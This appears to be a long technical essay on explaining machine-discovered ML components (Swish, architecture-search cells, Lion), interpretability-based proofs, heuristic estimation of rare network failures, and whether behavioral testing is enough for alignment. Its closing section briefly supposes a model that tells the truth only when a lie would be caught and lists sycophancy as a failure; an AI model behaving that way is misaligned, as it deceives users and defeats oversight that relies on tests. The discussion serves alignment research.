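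Xia and colleagues say they tested few kinds of model and have not shown whether the rules transfer to conversation, programming or using software tools. They present their explanations of why the rules work as hypotheses, because they did not isolate the effect of each change.

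## Explaining discovered components after the fact: Swish, architecture-search cells and Lion

POISE's training rules are new, but researchers have had years to test explanations of three older products of automated search: the activation function Swish, the cells from architecture search, and the optimizer Lion. They now have a theory they can use to predict Lion's behavior. They still have only loose explanations of Swish, and there was less to explain about the cells than people had thought.

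### A convincing explanation that failed

People also explain their own designs after the fact, and they can be wrong. Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, rescales the numbers inside a network so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of training examples. With it, an image network reached its earlier accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that the numbers a layer receives keep shifting as the earlier layers learn, and that normalization speeds up training by holding them steady.

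In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalization speeds up training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. They added random noise after each normalization step and kept changing the noise's mean and spread, which made the inputs shift more than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as fast as one with ordinary batch normalization. They proposed instead that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, so a gradient stays reliable over a longer step. Other ways of rescaling the inputs worked about as well.

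Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation had fitted the results known in 2015. Four checks help to separate an explanation from a story fitted to a known result:

1. *There is an effect to explain.* The component is still better after people have tuned its rivals equally well and compared it with random designs.
2. *The explanation does not apply equally to the rivals.* A property that both designs share can't be the reason one of them is better.
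3. *Changing the supposed cause changes the result.* Santurkar and colleagues' noise experiment was a check of this kind.
4. *It gives correct answers about new cases.* As in the working tests of understanding, the answer has to come before the experiment. It must also be possible for the answer to be wrong.

### Swish

In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for a replacement for ReLU. They built candidates from about 25 functions of one number, such as x², sin x and the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and ten ways of combining two numbers. The simplest candidates apply two of the functions to x and combine the results, which gives about 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 possibilities, few enough to try them all. For more complicated candidates, they trained a neural network to propose functions, using the scores of its proposals as feedback. Each score was the accuracy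 of a small image-recognition network after 10,000 training steps.

The best find was Swish:

f(x) = x · σ(βx)

Here β is either fixed at 1 or learned during training. Like ReLU, Swish is close to 0 for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. In between, it curves gently and dips below zero, reaching a minimum of about −0.28 at x = −1.28 if β is 1.

Swish beat ReLU on all nine types of model tested. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the median accuracy of three runs rose from 73.6% to 74.9% in Mobile NASNet-A. (The paper reports this gain as 0.9 points in its abstract and 1.4 in its text.) It rose from 79.6% to 80.2% in Inception-ResNet-v2, but by only 0.1 points in Inception-v4. Other top-scoring functions from the search did not transfer as well. One reached only 52.8% in a larger network where ReLU reached 74.2%.

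With β = 1, Swish is identical to SiLU, which Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for reinforcement learning. It is also very close to GELU, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had derived in 2016. They supposed that a network keeps each input with a probability that rises with the input and otherwise replaces it with zero, and they took the average result. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, counts Swish as the first activation function to come from an automated search. But people had supplied most of the formula, because one of the ten ways the search could combine two numbers was σ(x₁) · x₂.

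Why might Swish be better than ReLU? Common answers are that it is smooth while ReLU has a corner at zero, that the dip helps, and that Swish is "self-gating", which means that x controls how much of itself gets through. Ramachandran and colleagues also tested functions with only some of these properties:

| Function | Smooth | Has a dip | CIFAR-100 images (%) | ImageNet, MobileNet (%) | Translation score |
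|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | No | 74.2 | 72.0 | 27.8 |
| Swish, β = 1 | Yes | Yes | 75.1 | 74.2 | 28.0 |
| GELU | Yes | Yes | 74.7 | 73.5 | 27.3 |
| Softplus, log(1 + eˣ) | Yes | No | 76.0 | 73.6 | 23.6 |
| PReLU, a line with a learned slope below zero | No | No | 74.5 | 74.2 | 27.7 |

Smoothness alone is not enough to make an activation function work well, because Softplus is smooth and did very badly at translation. Smoothness may not be necessary either, since PReLU has a corner and matched Swish in MobileNet.

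Ramachandran and colleagues concluded that Swish's dip was important because a large share of the inputs to Swish in a trained network lay between −5 and 0. This shows that inputs land there, but not that the dip improves the network's performance. Another of the best functions from their search, max(x, σ(x)), has no dip and beat Swish in two of three networks on CIFAR-100. A more direct test would hold the curve at −0.28 for all x below −1.28, which removes the dip and leaves the rest unchanged.

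Self-gating fails the second check because ReLU also multiplies x by a gate that depends on x. ReLU's gate is always 0 or 1, while Swish's opens gradually. Swish approaches ReLU when β is very large and becomes the straight line x/2 when β is 0. In Mobile NASNet-A, training could have moved β towards either extreme, but the learned values were mostly between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1. This suggests that a gradual gate works well there, but doesn't explain why.

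Swish helped people reject an older explanation of ReLU's success. Many had thought ReLU worked well because its slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, which lets gradients pass back through many layers without shrinking. Swish with β = 1 has a slope below 1 for all inputs under about 1.28, yet it works in very deep networks. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest that modern networks no longer need ReLU's slope of 1 because they have shortcuts that carry numbers past each layer.

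Swish became most widely used inside gated layers, which Noam Shazeer of Google tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A gated layer makes two transformed copies of its input, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the two together. Llama-style language models use the version with Swish, called SwiGLU. In Shazeer's tests, the loss was 1.677 with an ordinary ReLU layer, 1.683 with an ordinary Swish layer and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A gated layer with no activation function reached 1.648, so most of the improvement came from the multiplication rather than the shape of Swish. Shazeer offered no explanation of why gated layers work and credited "divine benevolence". Developers adopted them because of the test results.

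### Cells from architecture search

An architecture search usually designs only a *cell*, a small block that people copy about 20 times to build the network. A typical cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it. Inside the cell, four or five nodes each take two earlier results, apply an operation to each, and combine them. One such operation is a convolution, which processes small patches of an image. The search chooses the connections and the operations.

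*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the cells from five well-known searches. Although the search methods differed, the cells were similarly wide and shallow because most nodes were connected directly to the cell's inputs.

To test whether this mattered, Shu and colleagues rewired the cells at random and trained the results. The original cells learned faster and more steadily than deeper, narrower versions. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the rewired versions failed to train, but the original still trained. When they kept the wiring and swapped the operations at random, training speed hardly changed. This is good evidence that the wiring makes these cells learn quickly.

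They also explained how it does so. In a deep cell, each layer acts on the previous layer's output, so their effects multiply. If three layers can each stretch their inputs by a factor of 1.5, the gradient for the fourth layer's weights may be up to 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as sensitive to changes in those weights. In a wide cell, each layer reads the input directly, so the factors don't multiply. Shu and colleagues proved this for a simplified cell with no activation functions inside it.

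However, this explains why the searches selected these cells, not how well the cells perform after full training. To save computing time, the searches evaluated candidates after very little training, which favored cells that learn quickly. Every popular cell in the comparison except AmoebaNet's had at least one randomly rewired version that was more accurate after full training.

Shu and colleagues then rebuilt all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. If that shape made networks more accurate, errors should have fallen on every dataset. They fell for all five cells on CIFAR-100, but rose for four of the five on the similar CIFAR-10 and for all five on a smaller version of ImageNet.

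Other researchers asked whether the chosen cells were any better than random ones. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed in 2019 that picking cells at random from the same set of possibilities, and keeping the best, gave results comparable to those of leading search methods. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2020), Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight methods on five datasets and found that all of them struggled to clearly beat the average random design. Accuracy varied so little between cells that the random starting weights could change their ranking. The training procedure, and the overall layout that people had fixed in advance, mattered more than the choice of cell.

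The cells therefore largely fail the first check. They are good, but most neighboring cells are too, so explaining why they are good would have to start with the choices people made before the search began.

### Lion's search and update rule

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found Lion through an evolutionary search, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They wrote the optimizer AdamW as a short program and let the search insert, delete and change lines. When they tried two million random programs instead, the best was still much worse than AdamW. The search scored programs on small models that took at most 20 minutes to train. Many winners did badly on larger models, so the researchers tested the most promising ones at 10 and then 100 times the scale.

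The winning program was more complicated than it needed to be. The researchers deleted an arcsine and two other operations without making the results worse. The program also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of finding its sign. It updated its memory v in two steps, with constants of roughly 0.9 and 1.1. If g is the gradient, these steps amount to one:

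−0.1g + 1.1(0.1g + 0.9v) = 0.01g + 0.99v

What remained was Lion. For each weight x, it stores a running average m of past gradients and repeats four steps:

1. c = 0.9m + 0.1g
2. u = +1 if c is positive, −1 if c is negative
3. m ← 0.99m + 0.01g
4. x ← x − η(u + λx)

Step 1 mixes the average with the current gradient, and step 2 keeps only the direction. Step 3 updates the average slowly, so it reflects a long history. Step 4 moves the weight by an amount set by the learning rate η. The term λx is *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero. Lion stores one average per weight, while Adam stores two. One image model needed 16 chips with AdamW but only eight with Lion.

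Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of the Transformer ViT-B/16 from 75.5% to 77.4%. For ResNet-50, an older type of network, the gain was only 0.1 points. Some image models trained with Lion reached the same accuracy as with AdamW using a fifth of the computation. But Lion did not achieve a lower loss than the established optimizer Adafactor on language models of up to 7.5 billion weights trained on a very large dataset.

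Chen, Liang and colleagues suggested that keeping only the sign adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely. ViT-B/16 did make more errors on its training images with Lion than with AdamW, and fewer on new images, but many other kinds of regularization would have the same effect. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) offers nearly the opposite explanation, that gradients in language-model training are occasionally extreme and taking the sign limits how far any one of them can move a weight.

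In a more informative experiment, Chen, Liang and colleagues replaced Lion's two averages with a single one for both the update and the memory. The accuracy of a smaller Transformer fell from 79.5% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%, so the sign operation alone does not account for Lion's results.

### A limit on every weight

Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin found a better explanation of one part of Lion. They proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion with weight decay λ minimizes the loss subject to every weight staying between −1/λ and 1/λ.

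It is easy to see where the limit comes from. If x is greater than 1/λ, then λx is greater than 1, so u + λx is positive even when u is −1. Step 4 then reduces the weight whatever the gradient is. A weight already inside the limit can't leave. If ηλ is less than 1, the largest value it can reach in one step is

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

The same argument works for negative weights. Proving that Lion also reduces the loss inside the limit was harder. Chen, Liu and colleagues combined the loss, the weights and the running average into a quantity and showed that it never rises during training once the weights are inside the limit, at least when the steps are infinitely small. They also proved an approximate version of this result for ordinary steps.

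In an example with a single weight x, the loss f(x) = (x − 3)²/2 has gradient x − 3 and is lowest at x = 3. The weight starts at x = 0, with m = 0 and η = 0.01.

With λ = 1, the limit is 1. The gradient is negative everywhere below 3, so u is always −1 and step 4 becomes x ← x + 0.01(1 − x). The weight is 0.01 after one step, 0.63 after 100 and 0.99 after 500. It approaches 1 and never reaches 3.

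With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, so the weight can reach 3. It climbs past 3 because the running average still points upwards, then turns back and settles near 3 after a few shrinking swings.

Plain gradient descent with the same weight decay behaves differently. It stops where (x − 3) + λx = 0, at x = 3/(1 + λ):

| λ | Lion's limit | Lion settles near | Gradient descent settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
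| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 2.73 |

In this example, Lion's weight decay changes the final answer only when λ exceeds 1/3, while gradient descent's weight decay always changes it. If we multiply the loss by 10 and keep λ = 1, gradient descent settles at 2.73 instead of 1.5. Lion still settles at 1 because the signs have not changed.

These predictions could have been wrong, but Chen, Liu and colleagues confirmed the main ones in real networks. In an image network with λ = 10, all the weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps. The final loss began to rise only when λ passed about 0.56. The idea that the sign adds noise gives no reason to expect either result.

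*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that weights never reach the limit if the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps are small enough. Google's language model with 7.5 billion weights had λ = 0.01, so its limit was 100. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 100,000 steps, no weight could have grown by more than about 10, so the limit can't explain anything about that model. The limit may well have mattered for ViT-B/16 when it was trained with strong image augmentation, because λ was 10 and the limit was 0.1.

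### New optimizers from the theory

Chen, Liu and colleagues' proof also works when the sign function is replaced with other rules from a broad mathematical class, a family they called Lion-K. They worked out the condition each rule would impose on the weights. For example, ignoring every c below some size adds a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. Another rule limits the combined size of all the weights instead of each one separately. In tests on image and language models, the weights stayed within the predicted limits. The original sign rule worked best in Transformers, the type of network used in the search, but not in ResNet-50.

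Muon, a 2024 optimizer that people designed independently of the Lion-K family, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each update to have a similar strength in every direction. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon belongs to the family, so with weight decay λ, it keeps each matrix from stretching its input by more than a factor of 1/λ.

Researchers have also used the theory to remove the limit. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies decay to a weight only when the running average is pushing that weight towards zero. In the example with λ = 1, the weight is moving away from zero, so it does not decay and can reach 3. *OLion* (2026) instead combines Lion's limit with Muon's. It trained language models of up to 7 billion weights faster than Lion, Muon or AdamW, but the other three ran with default settings, and better tuning might have narrowed the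 gap.

By the third and fourth checks, this is a good explanation of what weight decay does in Lion, but it doesn't explain why Lion learns quickly. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* also proves that Lion approaches a stationary point of the loss at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent. Because stochastic gradient descent is slower in practice, this shared guarantee can't explain Lion's speed. Chen, Liu and colleagues admit that they found their proof partly by working backwards and guessing, and that they have no intuitive picture of how Lion moves. They also don't know why a random search found an algorithm with such an orderly theory.

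*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates, and presents this as independent evidence that they work. But that search scored optimizers on runs of only 500 steps, so both searches may have favored rules that make fast early progress.

### How large is Lion's advantage?

Recent comparisons cast doubt on whether Lion has much advantage in language models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimizers with equal care on models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Many earlier studies had reported that a new optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW, but tuning AdamW's learning rate alone in a common set-up could produce a speedup that large. Lion and the other optimizers that treat each weight separately were about as fast as AdamW. Those that use whole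 matrices, such as Muon and SOAP, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in small models and 1.1 times as fast in the largest.

Lion should also gain a lot from larger batches, because they make the sign of the measured gradient more reliable. Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 0.1 and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The sign is then right only 54% of the time. A batch 100 times as large reduces the noise to 0.1, and the sign is right 84% of the time. Chen, Liang and colleagues had seen this benefit with images, where Lion did best with 4,096 examples per batch and AdamW with 256. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) expected the same in language models. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they report that Lion improved greatly when they increased the batch from 16,000 tokens to 131,000.

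Lion's update rule also led to tuning advice. Lion moves every weight by the full learning rate, while Adam's steps are usually smaller. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore recommended a lower learning rate for Lion and, to compensate, a higher weight decay. Consistent with this advice, Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. In *PowerStep* (2026), Lion came close to AdamW at the recommended learning rate but became unstable at AdamW's learning rate.

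The advice to use a lower learning rate for Lion than for AdamW has been more reliable than the suggested reduction, usually a factor of 3 to 10. In the tests in *ZEMA* (2026), AdamW's best rate was 0.008, but Lion failed to train even at about 0.001. Lion's best rate, with a high weight decay, was 0.0002, 40 times lower than AdamW's. The theory of the limit doesn't help in choosing the rate, because it describes where the weights can end up, not how large a step can be before a particular network fails to train.

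At larger scales, the strongest rivals to AdamW are now optimizers designed by people. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of weights and trillions of training tokens. The search that found Lion could not have found SOAP, because its building blocks did not include the functions needed for Shampoo, the earlier optimizer that SOAP is based on.

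## When an explanation is what makes verification possible

Chen, Liu and colleagues could prove that Lion keeps every weight within a limit because they understood its update rule. Proofs about trained networks depend even more on such understanding. A computer could in principle prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, but most tasks have far too many inputs. Someone who knows how the network reaches its answers can sometimes show that the results for a small number of cases determine the results for all the others.

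### A network that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to test them all for comparison. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

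They then used *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out a network's algorithm from its weights. Each network has a single *attention* step, which divides a fixed amount of attention among the four numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so if the input is 5, 20, 35, 37, the 37 receives about 92% of the total. Each number then adds to its own output score in proportion to its attention, and the network outputs the number with the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, although the last one has a small extra effect.

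This account suggests where errors should occur. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. Near-ties could also cause errors. If the input is 36, 36, 36, 37, the 37 receives only 53% of the attention and the three 36s share the rest, so a minor component of the network could change the answer.

### Shortening the proof

To see how the mechanism shortens a proof, take the input 5, 20, 37, 12 and ignore the effect of order, except that 12 comes last. A wrong answer such as 36 can beat 37 only if a certain sum is positive. Each of the four numbers contributes one term to this sum. With 37 and the final 12 fixed, the other two terms depend only on their own numbers, so we can call them g(5) and g(20). Then

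g(5) + g(20) ≤ the larger of 2g(5) and 2g(20).

If 36 scores lower than 37 on both 5, 5, 37, 12 and 20, 20, 37, 12, it must also score lower on 5, 20, 37, 12. The computer therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. There are roughly 64³ such combinations, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

The "sub-cubic" proofs go further and consider only pairs of numbers. They rely on the rest of the explanation, including the claim that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

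| Proof | What the computer goes through | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |

The percentages are averages over the 151 networks. They are guaranteed minimums, so a network with a bound of 70.2% may be correct on more than 70.2% of inputs. The shorter proofs give smaller bounds because they count an input as wrong whenever they can't rule out an error.

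The last two rows show how much one piece of understanding can add without making the proof noticeably longer. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes 10 − y, give or take 0.1, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is never below 9.9. But if we minimize each part separately, we get 0 and −0.1, for a bound of only −0.1, because the two minima use different values of y. The averaging trick moves the predictable part, 10 − y, into the first minimum, which becomes 10. Subtracting the remaining 0.1 gives a bound of 9.9. To use the trick, a person has to know which parts of the network vary with which numbers.

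Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They also applied these strategies to 604 more networks, which pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about a billion trillion times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

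These proofs assume the computer's arithmetic is exact, so a complete guarantee would also need a bound on rounding errors. They also depend on having an exact specification, in this case that the output must be the largest number. Most learning components have no such specification.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues propose using proofs about neural networks to grade explanations of them. In the general method described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A more accurate explanation should give a minimum closer to the network's actual accuracy, and a simpler one should need less computation.

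To test this, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 unexplained, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. The researchers also compared the bounds for different networks, using proofs of the same length that approximate attention as depending only on size. The bounds tended to be tighter for networks where this approximation was more accurate.

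A proof's length has to be judged together with the tightness of its bound. A one-line proof that accuracy is at least 0% is as short as possible but shows no understanding. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds, because a shorter description of a network usually leaves more out.

Even a short proof with a tight bound is only evidence of understanding, because a computer might find one that nobody can follow, as with the proofs from the imagined circuit oracle. A person can also understand a network better than its shortest proofs suggest. The attention-and-copying account predicts most of what these networks do, but the proofs that use it most fully guarantee only about 70%. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no fundamentally new insights about the networks.

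### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to a proof is the small part of a network that nobody can explain, because the proof has to hold even if that part behaves as badly as possible. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each of which may be off by 1%. If the errors are random and independent, the result is typically off by about 10%. In the worst case, every step is 1% too high, and the result is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times what it should be.

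Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a calculation with far fewer steps. The networks compute attention by multiplying a few matrices. Approximating the whole product introduced only a small error, but when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

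Follow-up work has run into the same problem in larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each network by giving a general procedure for turning a *crosscoder* into a proof. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the original network's activity at many layers as a combination of a few features. At each layer, the error from the previous layer can grow, and features that affect the same neuron add a new error.

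The main experiments used a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for single layers but not for the whole model. Training the crosscoder to keep features apart helped by raising the largest feature's share of the activity at a neuron from 30% to 80% on average, but it also made the crosscoder's description of the model about 20% less accurate. The errors were still far too large for a useful proof about the whole model.

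### Estimates that people can revise

A *heuristic argument* replaces the worst case with a best guess. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians often use informally. If we know the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate how likely both are to happen, then revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

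Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for all x below a million would give an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

But the two events are connected. If x is odd, so is x + 2. Both are odd half the time, while independence would give a quarter, so we double the estimate to about 12,500. The chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, while independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4 and get about 9,370. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

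Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this argument gives a good reason to expect it. Unlike counting pairs, the argument also explains the number, because each correction corresponds to a fact about the primes.

In this example, doubling the estimate was a valid step, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen sometimes with any method of this kind, however good. Missing a connection can cause a much larger error. The same first step predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, with no sign that anything is wrong, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

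In 2022 there was also no exact rule for which heuristic arguments to accept. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that such a rule should have, including that irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, but they knew of no rule with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that an estimate is too low, the estimate should already have been higher.

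### From prime numbers to neural networks

These papers come from the Alignment Research Center, which wants to estimate how often a network will do something very rare and harmful. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately.

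This saving is possible only if the three conditions are independent. If a single unusual kind of input triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone has to know the network well enough to rule this out.

That "someone" may be an algorithm, because the center expects a full explanation of a network to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible to people. The algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate. To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, the center requires an explanation to support good estimates on many randomly chosen questions about the network. This requirement resembles the working tests of understanding, except that no human needs to pass it.

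Progress so far is mostly on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs. The method tracks summary statistics, such as the average and spread of the numbers in each layer, and calculates how each layer changes them. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as random testing, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. But random weights lack the learned structure that makes trained networks hard to explain.

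*AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, shows how hard even tiny trained networks are to explain. The networks perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The center's researchers fully explained one with ten weights, which compares two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. They worked out where its answers change and calculated the error rate almost exactly in a handful of operations.

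At publication, the largest network that the researchers more or less understood had 32 weights. They had also seriously tried to understand one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They found that one neuron tracks the largest number so far and that others track the largest number with one left out. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they could not explain most of the other neurons in the trained network, or use what they knew to estimate its accuracy as efficiently as random testing does. By the working tests, they could apply an idea to a new design but could not predict how often the original network fails.

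An outside commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious program that tested the assumptions behind such estimates before making them the basis of a universal theory. The center replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the center, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely right. He gives the second, that finding such explanations is practical, a "less than 50-50" chance, and he puts the chance of reaching the center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

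### Extracting an algorithm and checking that instead

Another approach is to work out what algorithm a network has learned, write it down, and verify the written version. This version is an ordinary algorithm, which is much easier to check than a network.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MIPS that automates this for simple tasks. MIPS trains small networks that read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. It searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right, then simplifies that network's weights and examines its memory. If the memory takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, MIPS subtracts 0.2 and divides by 1.5 to convert them to the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that connect the inputs, the memory and the outputs, and writes them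 as a Python program.

The memory states of a network that adds binary numbers fell into four clusters. The clusters represent the possible values of two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry, as in addition on paper. This makes a proof easy, because each position has only eight possible combinations of two input digits and a carry. A program that handles all eight correctly and passes on the right carry is correct for numbers of any length, while tests of the original network cover only the lengths people try.

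MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, did not. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the program was right on every example they checked, but they did not prove the programs correct. They had left out tasks that the networks failed to learn perfectly.

In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) extracted an algorithm from a trained network and proved it correct for every input. A Dyck path has equal numbers of up and down steps and never goes below its starting height. The *zeta map* is a known, reversible way of turning each Dyck path into another. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 339,716 weights on the 742,900 paths with 13 steps up and 13 down, and it learned the map almost perfectly.

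They then looked at which input steps received attention as the network wrote its output. Attention began with steps at the highest level and often moved on to the next step down, while the up steps received little. Attention patterns can mislead, so they ran two more checks. Blocking attention to all the up steps barely reduced accuracy, and a linear formula could recover the height at each step from the network's internal numbers 84% of the time.

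These clues led them to an algorithm that starts at the peaks of a path and works outwards and downwards. We can get the same output by noting the height after each step, then reading the steps from the highest level to the lowest, right to left within each level. If 1 means up and 0 means down, the path 110100 has heights 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The steps at height 2 give 11, those at height 1 give 001, and the one at height 0 gives 0, so the output is 110010.

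Huang and colleagues proved that their algorithm matches the zeta map for paths of every length, apart from a convention about reading direction. They present it as a new description of the map, although an older one, the sweep map, also sorts steps by level. The proof uses standard combinatorics and does not rely on the network, so it would hold even if they had misread the attention patterns.

The proof therefore doesn't verify the network. Huang and colleagues describe what the network does as a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and note that small networks trained from different random starting weights can learn different solutions. Anyone who needs a guarantee can run the proven algorithm instead, but only if someone can extract a complete algorithm for the task.

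## The argument that verification is enough for alignment

Alignment is about making AI systems behave as people intend, but developers can rarely prove that a machine-designed component is good for this purpose, and they may wait years for an explanation of it. The strongest case for relying on verified behavior alone has four premises:

1. The safety of an AI system depends on how the finished system behaves.
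2. People can state which behaviors matter.
3. People can check for these behaviors, both before and during use.
4. A system that passes the checks will keep passing them.

If all four premises are true, nobody needs to know why a component works, as long as the systems built with it pass. The fourth is the most disputed because it concerns conditions that nobody has tested, and much of the case for understanding rests on doubts about it. The other three also face serious objections.

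### Judging a system by what it does

A learning component affects people only through the models trained with it. Developers who did not know about Lion's limit on the weights could still have avoided harmful weight-decay settings by watching the loss. Knowing a component's formula also does not replace examining the finished model. The formula for ReLU is simple, but nobody can tell from it whether a model that uses ReLU will lie to users.

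However, two models can behave identically in tests for different reasons. One may tell the truth in all circumstances, and the other only when a lie would probably be caught. A defender of the first premise can reply that these models do behave differently, but in a situation that nobody tested. The reply is sound, but it makes the premise less useful, because behavior in tests is then only evidence about the behavior that matters.

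When developers choose an optimizer, they can't yet judge the behavior of the model it will train, but they can treat every new model as untested, even if it shares components with earlier ones. A bad component then wastes an expensive training run, but the resulting model reaches users only if the checks miss the problem.

### Stating which behaviors matter

The argument requires only a list of behaviors that would make a system unacceptable, not a complete specification of good behavior, which nobody can write. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines ten such failures in one line each. Sycophancy, for example, means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

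Any such list leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues point out that some of these failures are new in the most capable models, while others were too minor in weaker models for anyone to have written a test for them. Testers can extend the list by having an AI model invent new scenarios and by turning each incident into a new test. This works for failures that first appear in a mild form, but not if the first case is a disaster.

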